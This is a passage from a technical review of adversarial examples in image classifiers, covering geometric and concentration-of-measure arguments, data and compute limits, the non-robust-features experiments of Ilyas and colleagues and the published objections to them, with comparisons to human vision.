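The trend across the 18 networks fits the theory, but robustness and dimension aren't independent here. If a network is robust, the search has to change a noise image a great deal before the network classifies it with high confidence. As the search goes on, the samples resemble the original noise less and depend more on the patterns the network responds to most strongly. That alone could lower the participation ratio, so a fall in dimension might be another sign of robustness instead of its cause.

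Adversarial training could also produce both effects separately. None of the 18 networks was trained with a method designed to reduce the dimension of its manifolds. A more direct test would train networks to reject meaningless images, without showing them small adversarial perturbations, and then measure their robust accuracy. If robust accuracy rose as the dimension fell, the causal claim would be much stronger.

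Feather and colleagues' results suggest that this might not work, since metamer recognisability and robustness were only weakly related among adversarially trained networks. But the two studies measure different things. Metamers match a network's response to one image, while a perceptual manifold includes everything the network confidently assigns to a class.

Networks with smaller manifolds aren't necessarily much more like people in other ways. Salvatore and colleagues compared the main directions of variation in the samples with those in natural photographs. The overlap was barely above chance, even for the most robust networks. So the samples from these networks vary along fewer dimensions, but mostly not the ones along which photographs vary.

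Recordings from monkeys support the same conclusion. In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2026) tested whether the same images are easy or hard for networks and monkeys to tell apart. For each pair of categories, such as cars and planes, they found the direction in the neural or network activity that best separates the two. They then measured each image's position along this direction and correlated the positions between a network and a monkey. The recordings came from IT and V4, an earlier area on the same pathway.

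The average correlation was 0.57 between two monkeys, 0.29 between monkeys and standard networks, and 0.27 between monkeys and adversarially trained networks. Adversarially trained networks correlated much more strongly with one another, at 0.69, so they seem to have converged on a common solution that is no closer to the monkeys'. The study used only about 100 neurons from each of two monkeys, so it can't rule out that adversarial training improves the match with other parts of the brain. The results also don't contradict the main claim of Salvatore and colleagues, who argue that lower-dimensional manifolds are probably necessary for human-like robustness, not that they are sufficient.

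## Mathematical arguments about high-dimensional classifiers

Several mathematical arguments derive adversarial examples from the large number of values in an image. Some apply to every possible classifier. Human vision is a classifier too, so these can't explain why people and networks differ. An argument can explain the difference only if it depends on something the two don't share, such as how they learn or how much data they learn from.

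### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues gave the simplest argument. A linear classifier multiplies each of an image's $D$ pixel values by a weight, adds up the results and chooses between two classes by comparing the total with a threshold. A perturbation $\delta$ shifts that total by $w\cdot\delta$. If no pixel value can change by more than $\epsilon$, the attacker does best by raising every value that has a positive weight and lowering every value that has a negative one, all by the full amount:

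$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} w\cdot\delta=\epsilon\sum_{i=1}^{D}|w_i|=\epsilon m D$$

Here $m$ is the average size of a weight. If the changes have random signs instead, they mostly cancel, and the typical shift is only about $\epsilon m\sqrt{D}$. The ratio between the two shifts is $\sqrt{D}$, or about 388 for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels. A tiny change to every pixel can therefore move the output a long way, even though random noise of the same size hardly moves it.

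Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, whereas earlier explanations had blamed their extreme non-linearity. They pointed out that designers choose components that behave almost linearly to make training easier. They also showed that a purely linear classifier has the same weakness. One such classifier told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% after a change of 0.25 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Their one-step attack also succeeded on deep networks, which fits the argument because a single step along the gradient works best if the network is close to linear over that distance.

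This arithmetic is not specific to artificial networks, so a brain area that added up its inputs in the same way would have the same weakness. The argument explains the difference between people and networks only if human vision is less linear over small changes, and it includes no evidence on whether this is true.

*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) objects that the total for the unaltered image can also grow with $D$. If each pixel adds a similar amount of evidence for the correct class, doubling the number of pixels doubles both the total and the shift the attacker can cause, so the attacker gains no advantage. Tanay and Griffin trained one linear classifier to distinguish 3s from 7s at 28 × 28 pixels and another at 200 × 200. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. To get 99% of the digits misclassified, the attacker needed a change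 with an L2 length of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones, which is about 0.16 per pixel at either size.

Their enlarged digits favour this objection, because with interpolation each new pixel repeats its neighbours' evidence. If the pixels' contributions to the total mostly cancelled, the total would grow more slowly than $D$ and the attacker would gain from extra pixels. The attacker's gain therefore depends on how the classifier combines evidence from the pixels, as well as on how many pixels there are.

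Tanay and Griffin also built a task on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of every image was random noise, and the right half was entirely black or entirely white. The classifier learned to ignore the left half, so the attack turned the right half grey, which people would also see as a change towards the other class. Even on real digits, the perturbations that fool linear classifiers are easy to see and look roughly like an average 3 minus an average 7. Those that fool GoogLeNet look like fine-grained noise, a difference that linearity alone doesn't explain.

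A deep network isn't linear over the whole length of an attack. Many networks consist of many linear pieces joined together, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found many such pieces between a photograph and its one-step adversarial version, with more in the direction of the attack than in random directions. That contradicts the strict form of the linear argument, though a function whose pieces have similar slopes could still be nearly linear overall.

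### A tilted boundary

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation starts from the fact that natural images occupy only a small part of image space. Training leads a network to separate the cat images from the dog images in its training data, but does little to constrain where the boundary goes outside the region of natural images, so the boundary may run very close to them.

Suppose that images vary in only two ways. The value $u$ is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, while $v$ is unrelated to the class and stays close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.01. A classifier that uses only the sign of $u$ separates the classes perfectly, and changing its answer takes a perturbation of length 1. A classifier that uses the sign of $u+10v$ is just as accurate, because $u+10v$ is nearly always between 0.7 and 1.3 for a cat. But lowering $v$ by 0.1 and $u$ by 0.01 makes this classifier label a typical cat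 as a dog. That perturbation has a length of about 0.1, compared with 1 for the first classifier.

Tanay and Griffin call this boundary tilting, and show that for linear classifiers it can make the perturbation needed to change the classifier's output arbitrarily small without affecting accuracy. In their experiments, a stronger penalty on large weights reduced the tilt. If $v$ also helped to predict the class, it would be a non-robust feature, which is a pattern that is useful on ordinary images but can be reversed by a small perturbation.

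This explanation could account for the difference between people and networks. If a visual system never relied on directions in which natural scenes barely vary, there would be no reason for its decision boundary to tilt, even if it faced the same images and was equally accurate. The explanation might also account for why perturbations made for robustly trained networks look meaningful to people. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt, so that the shortest way across the boundary runs through realistic images. Nobody has measured the tilt of a human boundary, though, and measuring it would need the same search that makes worst-case comparisons with people difficult.

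### How a few errors can be close to everything

Another group of arguments uses concentration of measure. On a sphere with many dimensions, almost all of the surface lies close to the equator, whichever direction you choose as north. On a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, a random point's height above the equator has a standard deviation of only about 0.045. A cap around the north pole that covers 1% of the surface therefore extends down to a height of about 0.10, so most points on the sphere are close to it.

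Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a bound on classifiers. Their task was to tell whether a point lay on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3, with points spread evenly over both. If a classifier gets a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a point on it to the nearest error is at most about

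$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{D}}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The bound holds for any classifier, because a cap is the shape that keeps errors furthest from the rest of the sphere. Scattering the same errors more widely only brings them closer to everything else.

The team trained a network on 50 million points in 500 dimensions, and it made no errors on 20 million test points. They then attacked it, keeping every altered point on its sphere so that its true class never changed, and found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the original points. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart. An error rate of one in ten million, roughly the lowest that a test of this size can detect, would allow an average distance of at most 0.23, so the network's 0.18 was close to the best possible for that error rate.

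People make errors too, so the bound would apply equally to them if photographs were spread evenly over a sphere. Photographs aren't spread that way, and Gilmer and colleagues found that even handwritten digits allow errors to be much further away than the sphere does. They constructed a set of errors that covered 1% of the digits but lay at an average distance of 6.59. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. A different system could therefore be about as accurate as the network but have its errors five times as far away. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, likewise treats the sphere result as a warning about geometry and as unlikely to explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

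### Limits that don't depend on making errors

A perfect classifier escapes the sphere bound. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, derived limits that apply even to classifiers that are always right. They assume that the images in each class are spread over the cube of all possible images, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Let $U$ be the highest density the class reaches, compared with an even spread over the whole cube. If the classifier gives this class at most half of the cube, then a random image from the class is either already misclassified or can change class within an L2 distance of $\epsilon$, with a probability of at least

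$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}$$

For an even spread, $U$ is 1, and a change of length 1 is enough for more than 99.9% of images. But $U$ grows very quickly when a class is more concentrated. If every pixel value in a class of ImageNet-sized images stayed within half of its range, $U$ would be $2^{150{,}528}$, and the formula would give no guarantee for perturbations shorter than about 129. That is about the distance between two natural photographs, so the theorem would not show that a small perturbation can change an image's class.

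Shafahi and colleagues make a similar point by enlarging images of digits, replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. This adds dimensions but no information. They proved that doubling the width and height exactly doubles the unavoidable perturbation length, so the change per pixel stays the same. But standard networks became much easier to fool on the larger digits, so the cause must have been the training. For adversarially trained networks, the length of the successful perturbations did double, as the theorem predicts.

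The content of the images seems to matter more than their size. Digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels have 3,136 values and CIFAR-10 photographs have 3,072, but networks were far easier to fool on the photographs, with or without adversarial training. The team thinks this is because neighbouring pixels in photographs are less closely related, which makes each class more spread out. If they are right, photographs limit the robustness of every classifier, including people, more strictly than digits do.

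Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, make a different assumption about images. They suppose that a generator produces every image from a list of $d$ hidden numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution. The hidden numbers might stand for things like lighting or the shape of an object. The generator must be smooth, so that changing the hidden numbers by a distance $t$ moves the image by at most $Lt$. If no class covers more than half of the images, the share of images whose class changes within a distance $\eta$ is at least

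$$1-\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\;e^{-(\eta/L)^2/2}$$

At $\eta=2L$, this is 83%. After suitable scaling, a typical image has length about $\sqrt{d}$, so the perturbation is about $2L/\sqrt{d}$ of the image's length. If $L$ is 1, that is 20% for 100 hidden numbers and 2% for 10,000.

Fawzi and colleagues apply this to people. If a smooth generator with very many latent variables describes natural images, then some small perturbations must change people's answers. So if people do withstand small perturbations, natural images can't come from such a generator. The theorem covers every change of answer, including correct ones, since a perturbation might turn a picture of a dog into a picture of a real cat that looks much like it. The theorem implies that some images from such a generator must be close to the edge of their class.

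To see how much of the networks' weakness this explains, Fawzi and colleagues fitted a generator with 100 latent variables to CIFAR-10. The table gives the relative size of perturbation needed to change the class of a quarter of the images. Realistic changes are those the generator can produce.

| Kind of change | Limit for any classifier | Standard network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
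| Realistic changes only | 0.10 | 0.0059 | 0.0083 |
| Any change | 0.10 | 0.0002 | 0.0020 |

For ordinary attacks, the standard network is 500 times more fragile than the theorem requires, and the adversarially trained network is 50 times more fragile. People could be far more robust than either network without exceeding the theorem's limit on robustness. That limit also depends on how well the generator imitates photographs, and the team suspects the limit is too high.

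A related theorem on transfer shows that two classifiers that agree on nearly all images must share some perturbations that change both of their answers. If a person and a network disagreed on 5% of the generated images, at least 73% of the images would have a shared perturbation of length $2L$. This may partly explain why experimenters can use networks to find changes that affect people. But the theorem doesn't show that attacking the network will find the shared perturbations, and the network may have many shorter ones that people don't share.

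### From errors in noise to nearby errors

The arguments so far need an assumption about the distribution of natural images, which nobody can describe exactly. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) avoided this assumption by considering noisy copies of a single image, because the experimenter chooses the distribution of those copies.

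Take a 224 × 224 colour photograph and add normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma=0.1$ to every pixel value. Suppose that a classifier gets 1% of these noisy copies wrong. The reasoning then has three steps:

1. Among all possible sets of errors that contain 1% of the noisy copies, the set that keeps a typical copy furthest from an error has a flat boundary. This is the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality.
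2. Only the noise perpendicular to that boundary can carry a copy across it. In any single direction, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, however many pixels the image has.
3. One per cent of a normal distribution lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above its centre. The boundary is therefore $0.1\times 2.33=0.23$ from the median noisy copy, and any other shape of error set would be at least as close.

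The noise has a length of about $0.1\times 388=39$, so each noisy copy is about that far from the original photograph, yet half of the copies lie within 0.23 of an error. A classifier can avoid this only by making fewer errors in noise.

The theorem covers only the noisy copies. For the clean photograph, the same distance of 0.23 is exact if the classifier is linear, but a network's boundary might bend away from the photograph. Ford and colleagues therefore tested several networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and for most images the distance to the nearest error was close to the linear prediction. For example, one ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda as a miniature poodle. The linear formula predicts such an error at a distance of 0.246 from the clean picture, and an attack found one at 0.189.

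Adversarial training reduced errors on noisy inputs as well as errors under attack. Several earlier defences that only hid the network's gradients didn't improve accuracy on noisy inputs, so testing them on such inputs would have given an early warning that they didn't work. One robustly trained network for handwritten digits was an exception, since it resisted small perturbations without doing better on noisy inputs.

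Ford and colleagues also found that training on large amounts of noise moderately improves robustness. This is compatible with the poor result that Goodfellow and colleagues got from noise training, because their noise had the same per-pixel limit as the attack. The formula relates an attack to noise many times longer than the attack itself.

### Whether the noise argument applies to people

People also make errors in noise. In experiments by Gaziv and colleagues, noise of length up to 30 raised people's error rate by 1.8 percentage points. Suppose these extra errors were spread evenly over the photographs and came from particular noisy pictures that people always misname. Noise of length 30 has a standard deviation of about 0.077 per pixel value, so half of the noisy pictures would lie within a distance of 0.16 of one that people misname. That distance is far smaller than any perturbation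 known to change what people call a picture.

But the theorem applies only to a fixed set of errors, and people's answers vary. Two people might each misname 1% of a photograph's noisy copies. If one of them always misnames the same copies and no others, the theorem applies to that person exactly as it does to a network. The other person blinks or presses the wrong button on a random 1% of trials, and would name every copy correctly on nearly any other occasion. This person has no fixed set of misnamed pictures, so the theorem implies nothing about adversarial examples for them. An experiment that shows each picture once can't distinguish these two people.

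Real people are probably somewhere in between, with some noisy pictures harder than others. A simple model shows how much the variation could matter. Imagine an observer who works like a linear classifier, but whose internal total varies from trial to trial by as much as if someone had added noise of standard deviation $s$ to each pixel value. If this observer makes errors at a rate $\mu$, the distance from the clean picture to the point where right and wrong answers are equally likely is

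$$d=-\sqrt{\sigma^2+s^2}\;\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

With no internal variation, an error rate of 1% at $\sigma=0.1$ gives a distance of 0.23. With internal variation of $s=1$, the same error rate gives 2.3, ten times as far. This second observer also errs about 1% of the time on the clean picture, so most of its errors have nothing to do with the noise in the image. Applying Ford and colleagues' formula to the raw error rate would therefore greatly exaggerate the observer's weakness.

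Crossing the halfway point also means less for this observer than for a network. A small step across a network's boundary changes the answer every time, but the same step might only change the observer's chance of being right from 51% to 49%. An experimenter could measure how far the noise argument applies to people by showing each noisy picture many times and counting the ones people misname more than half the time. The theorem would then apply to that set of pictures. Without such data, people's error rate in noise doesn't predict nearby errors the way a network's does.

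### Limits on data, computation and size

A robust classifier can exist and still be hard to learn. Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that robustness can require more training data than accuracy does (cited in Gilmer et al.).

An invented example shows why. Images have 10,000 pixels, and those in one class follow a hidden pattern of +1s and −1s, while those in the other follow the same pattern with the signs reversed. Random noise with a standard deviation of 5 is added to every pixel, which hides the pattern almost completely. A linear classifier that uses one training image as its weights still gets more than 99.9% of new images right, because the noise in the weights cancels out over the many pixels. An attacker can make that noise add up instead by moving each pixel up or down according to the sign of its weight, and a change of only 0.5 per pixel makes nearly every answer wrong.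 If the weights are the average of 100 training images from one class, they follow the hidden pattern closely and the same attack almost never succeeds.

Gilmer and colleagues saw something similar on their spheres with a network that could represent the correct rule exactly. When trained on an unlimited supply of new points, the network learned that rule and had no adversarial examples. When trained on a million points, it made no errors in 20 million tests, but most of its 500 coefficients were outside the correct range, so attacks still succeeded. But more data may not always be enough. When the team started the network at a correct solution and continued training, the average loss fell and adversarial examples reappeared within about a thousand steps.

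The data argument could explain why people and networks differ, since people learn from a very different supply of images. This is still an open question, because no theorem establishes how much visual experience is enough to recognise animals robustly, or how to convert a child's experience into an equivalent number of photographs.

Bubeck and colleagues made the corresponding argument about computation in *Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints*. They constructed a task in which a small amount of data contains enough information to learn a robust classifier and an accurate one is easy to find, but a large family of efficient learning methods can't find a robust one. This kind of limit applies to brains too, because they also have limited time and energy. If people are robust on natural images, either recognising objects isn't this kind of task or evolution has already done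 much of the search for a robust classifier.

Networks may also be too small to be robust. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021), Bubeck and Sellke considered networks that fit $N$ training examples with partly random labels so closely that they fit some of the randomness too. About $N$ parameters are enough for such a fit, but the network needs about $N\times D$, where $D is the number of values in each input, if the fit is to be smooth, meaning that small changes to the input cause only small changes to the output. For 1.3 million photographs of 150,528 values, that would be about 200 billion parameters, or fewer if photographs really vary in fewer dimensions. This agrees with the finding by Mądry and colleagues that adversarial training needs large networks. It could also help explain why people are less easily fooled, if the brain has more capacity available for vision.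 But there is no agreed way to count a brain's parameters, and a network that is large enough may still not be smooth.

Limited or misleading data can't be the only source of adversarial examples, because untrained networks have them too. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) extends this result to convolutional networks with random weights. The result depends on how the network is built, so it may not apply to brains. It also may not apply to trained networks, because training changes the weights.

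### When concentrated data allow robustness

The limits of Shafahi and colleagues become weak when each class fills only a tiny part of image space, so robustness can be possible in that case. Suppose that every natural photograph of a cat is at an L2 distance of at least 20 from every natural photograph of a dog. A classifier that gives each image the class of the nearest natural photograph then withstands any perturbation shorter than 10, regardless of the number of pixels. But this classifier would need access to every possible natural photograph, and a nearest-photograph rule based on a limited collection has no such guarantee. On the two spheres, for example, points on the outer sphere are usually closer to points on the inner sphere than to other points on the outer one, so a rule based on the nearest training point fails. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) nevertheless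 constructs a robust classifier for that task, using the pattern of distances among all the points.

Fawzi and colleagues prove a more general version. Suppose a classifier withstands realistic changes up to a length $r$, meaning changes that turn one natural image into another. A new classifier that replaces each image with the nearest natural image, then applies the old classifier, withstands all changes up to $r/2$, realistic or not. If an attacker moves a natural image by less than $r/2$, the nearest natural image to the result is also less than $r/2$ away from it. That natural image is therefore less than $r$ from the original image, so the old classifier gives both the same label.

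The standard CIFAR-10 network in the table withstood realistic changes about 30 times larger than arbitrary ones. Most of its weakness therefore lay in directions that the generator's images don't follow, as the boundary-tilting account would predict. Replacing each image with the nearest natural one before classifying it would in theory remove most of that difference without changing any answers on natural images. People would get the same protection if human vision interprets a slightly altered picture as the nearest plausible scene, but the theorem doesn't show that it does.

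A classifier might also avoid Shafahi and colleagues' result by declining to answer. They assume that the classifier labels every point in the cube, including images of pure static. A classifier that can answer "I don't know" can keep its classes small and far apart. People can do this, unlike ordinary image networks. An attacker could still push a photograph into the "don't know" region, but the classifier would no longer mistake a panda for a gibbon.

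Recent work has tried to make networks more concentrated by design. In *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, Ren, Du and colleagues (2026) train a network one layer at a time, so that each layer keeps images of the same class close together compared with images of different classes. On digits and small greyscale photographs, this network lost accuracy more slowly under attack than an ordinarily trained one. But the main experiments use only random noise and the one-step attack, and many defences that withstood the one-step attack later failed against stronger ones. Salvatore and colleagues look for the same kind of compactness in image space rather than in a network's layers, and their account is one of the few geometric ones that predict a difference between people and networks.

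## Experiments on what networks learn from their training data

The faint direction in the boundary-tilting example had nothing to do with cats or dogs. But in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue that networks often rely on faint patterns because those patterns do predict the class. Standard training rewards a network for using any pattern that helps it get the label right, including patterns people can't see. An attacker can then reverse the faint ones with a small perturbation.

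### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, such as a score for how furry the image is. They scale it to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over all images. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho>0$, if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[y\cdot f(x)\big]\ge\rho$$

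It is $\gamma$-robustly useful if a correlation of at least $\gamma$ survives the worst change in the allowed set $\Delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta}\,y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second for every $\gamma\ge0$. It helps classify clean images, but under attack it points to the wrong class on average.

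If a feature is just a weighted sum of pixel values, there is an exact formula for how much correlation an attack removes, which Goh (2019) derives in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*. For weights $a$ of length 1 and an L2 budget of $\epsilon$, it becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon}y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]=\mathbb{E}\big[y\cdot f(x)\big]-\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma_a}$$

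where $\sigma_a$ is the standard deviation of the images along the direction $a$. Take two features that each have a correlation of 0.3 with the label, and a budget of 0.5. If images vary by 5 along the first direction, the attack removes 0.1 and the feature is still useful. If they vary by only 0.05 along the second, the attack removes 10, and the feature becomes badly misleading. Non-robust features of this kind therefore lie along directions in which images barely vary, as in Tanay and Griffin's account, except that these directions also carry information about the class.

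### Training on images without the non-robust features

Nobody can list the features in a photograph and delete some of them, so Ilyas and colleagues used a robustly trained network as a filter:

1. Train a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 against L2 perturbations of up to 0.5.
2. For each training image, pick another training image at random as a starting point.
3. Adjust the starting image by gradient descent until the network's last layer before the output responds to it almost as it does to the first image.
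4. Give the result the first image's label, and train a new network on all the results by standard training.

The starting image is unrelated to the label, so any features the robust network doesn't use should not help the new network predict the class. As a control, the team made a second set the same way, but with a standard network as the filter. The table gives accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images.

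| Training | Clean images | Attacked, L2 budget 0.25 | Attacked, L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard, images filtered by the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Standard, images filtered by the standard network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

The network in the third row was never trained on an adversarial example, but it withstood far more attacks than the one in the first row. Changing the training images alone was enough to make a network more robust. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) treat this result as a counterexample to any claim that a standard part of training, such as the optimiser, makes a network vulnerable whatever the data.

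The gain is still well short of what adversarial training achieves. When the filtered images were instead built up from noise, a network trained on them withstood attacks with a budget of 0.25 on 77% of its training images, 62% of new filtered images and 48% of ordinary test images. So its robustness generalises imperfectly to new filtered images, and it drops further on ordinary images because they differ from filtered ones.

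*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) questions even this gain, reporting that such networks have limited robustness to AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, under an L-infinity limit. However, the usual L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows changes more than three times as large, in L2 distance, as the budget used to make the filter, so weak results at similar budgets wouldn't contradict the original findings.

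### Learning from pictures that look mislabelled

For the second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues made images in which only non-robust features matched the label. They slightly perturbed each training image until a standard network classified it as a chosen target class, then changed the image's label to that class. In one version, they chose the target at random. In the other, the target was always the next class on the list, so every image had a label that a person would call wrong, such as "deer" for a cat or "frog" for a dog.

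New networks trained only on these pictures still classified ordinary photographs correctly much of the time. The team ran the experiment on CIFAR-10, with an L2 budget of 0.5, and on nine groups of animals from ImageNet, with a budget of 3.

| Training images and labels | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on clean ImageNet animals |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
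| Perturbed towards a random class, labelled as that class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards the next class, labelled as that class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing is right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet percentages are harder to interpret because the groups are very unequal in size, with dogs accounting for 118 of the 203 original classes. The networks also reached 55% and 44% on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set that other researchers collected, so they hadn't merely adapted to quirks of the usual test set.

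The result in the last row is the most surprising, because each kind of visible object was consistently paired with the same wrong label in training. The networks could fit the training set with the rule "anything that looks like a cat is a deer" or with the rule "anything with the faint deer pattern is a deer". On a clean photograph of a deer, the first kind of rule gives "dog", the class after deer, and the second gives "deer". On CIFAR-10, the networks followed the faint pattern 43.7% of the time and the visible object 16.2% of the time. When the perturbations were made with a robustly trained network instead, these figures were 5.8% and 65.5%. A small attack rarely changes a robust network's answer, so those perturbations added little of the new class's pattern for other networks to learn.

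This is evidence that the perturbations exploit more than overfitting to chance patterns in one training set. If they exploited only those patterns, training a new network on the perturbations would not help it classify new photographs.

### Why perturbations transfer

The faint patterns in the training data also explain why a perturbation made for one network often fools another. If these patterns are real properties of photographs, networks with different architectures or training images will tend to learn some of the same ones, and a perturbation that reverses a shared pattern affects every network that learned it.

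Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five architectures on the "next class" pictures made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that scored best on clean photographs had presumably learned the most from the ResNet-50's non-robust features, and they were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Five architectures are weak evidence for a trend, but we wouldn't expect this one if adversarial examples exploited only mistakes specific to each network.

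If the data-based account is right, the small biases that Veerabadran and colleagues measured mean that people respond to some of these shared features but give them little weight.

### What adversarial training discards

Ilyas and colleagues also solved a simple case mathematically. Images from two classes follow normal distributions centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with variance $\sigma_i^2$ along each direction $i$. The most accurate classifier gives each direction a weight of $\mu_i/\sigma_i^2$, so directions with little variation get large weights even if the classes differ only slightly along them. Adversarial training against L2 perturbations leaves the centres alone, but in a close approximation to the problem it replaces each variance with a larger one:

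$$\sigma_{r}^2=\frac{\sigma^2}{2}+\frac{1}{\lambda}+\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda}+\frac{\sigma^4}{4}}$$

The term $1/\lambda$ grows with the perturbation budget. If it is 0.1, a direction's variance of 1 becomes 1.19, and the weight on that direction falls by 16%. A variance of 0.01 becomes 0.137, and the weight falls by 93%. The classifier therefore loses most of the evidence from low-variance directions, even though that evidence does help predict the class.

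This is one explanation for why the adversarially trained network above scored 90.8% on clean images instead of 95.3%. Having fewer features to learn from would also explain why robust learning needs more data, as Schmidt and colleagues proved for their example. The loss of accuracy isn't inevitable, though. Ilyas and colleagues describe another task in which a classifier can be both fully accurate and fully robust, but standard training finds an equally accurate one that is fragile.

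### Adversarial examples that carry no useful feature

In August 2019, the journal Distill published six replies to Ilyas and colleagues, along with their answers. The most damaging to a strong version of the theory came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He set out to find perturbations that fool one network without containing anything another network could learn from. Besides the target network $f$, he trained ten more networks $f_i$ of the same type, and moved the image at each step along

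$$-\Big(\nabla_x L(f,x,t)+\tfrac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\nabla_x L(f_i,x,y)\Big)$$

The first term makes the target network predict the wrong class $t$, while the second keeps the other ten networks predicting the correct class $y$. The search therefore avoids any pattern that all the networks have learned to associate with $t$, since it would mislead the other ten too.

Nakkiran then repeated the "next class" experiment with these pictures on CIFAR-10. The last two columns show how a newly trained network classified clean photographs.

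| Budget | Attack | Fools the target network | Fools another new network | Answers with the correct class | Answers with the next class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 8/255 | Standard | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| L2, 2.5 | Standard | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| L2, 2.5 | Nakkiran's | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

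Nakkiran's perturbations fooled the target network almost every time, but new networks trained on the perturbed images learned almost nothing about the true classes. Removing every useful non-robust feature from the training data might therefore leave plenty of adversarial examples. The table also shows that, with the standard L-infinity attack, the new network's predictions matched the visible object more often than the faint patterns when the two conflicted, the reverse of what Ilyas and colleagues had found.

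Nakkiran also built a task that he argues has no non-robust features under any reasonable definition. Each image is all black (−1) or all white (+1), with small random changes to each pixel, and 10% of the images have the wrong label. A simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel then flipped its answer on almost every test image. Stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust network. In this task, the network became vulnerable by bending its decision boundary to fit the wrong labels.

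Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that enough of them do that adversarial examples would remain even after engineers had fixed every such mistake. They also noted that Nakkiran's examples don't fool other networks, and that networks trained on them don't learn to classify ordinary images, as the link between transfer and useful features predicts. When they added his pictures to their comparison of five architectures, the new point fell on the same trend line.

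Nakkiran's perturbations don't fool other networks of the same architecture, so it would not be surprising if they didn't fool people either. The perturbations that need explaining are those that reliably transfer from one network to another but barely affect people.

### Other objections to the experiments

Some of the success with random labels may come from ordinary, visible features. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) trained a linear classifier on the randomly labeled pictures using only ten features that provably withstand small changes, and it classified 23.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Goh compares this with a total of 88%, but that figure is for the ImageNet animals. The CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%.

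Engstrom and colleagues explain how this can happen. For example, a feature might be +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attack might move it by 0.1. With random labels, the feature starts out unrelated to the label, so even a shift of 0.1 towards the labelled class creates a correlation that a network can learn. In the "next class" pictures, the same shift takes a feature from −1 to −0.9, which still strongly indicates the original class. Goh's classifier scored only 6.8% after training on those pictures, worse than guessing, so the "next class" version is much stronger evidence for non-robust features.

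The formal definition of a useful, non-robust feature has a separate weakness. Goh showed in his other reply that combining a useful, robust feature with a useless, fragile one produces a feature that meets the definition, although all its usefulness comes from the robust part. Nakkiran calls the definition vacuous because every dataset has non-robust features under it. Engstrom and colleagues accept Goh's point but say their experiment rules such mixtures out. They argue that with such mixtures, an attack would flip only the useless part, so networks trained on the "next class" pictures would learn the wrong class and fail on clean photographs.

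Goh also looked for a real example of a useful but non-robust feature by comparing frogs with trucks on CIFAR-10. None of the linear features he started from was both clearly useful and non-robust, so he had to combine many weak, fragile ones to get one that was. This resembles Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that small effects add up over many pixels.

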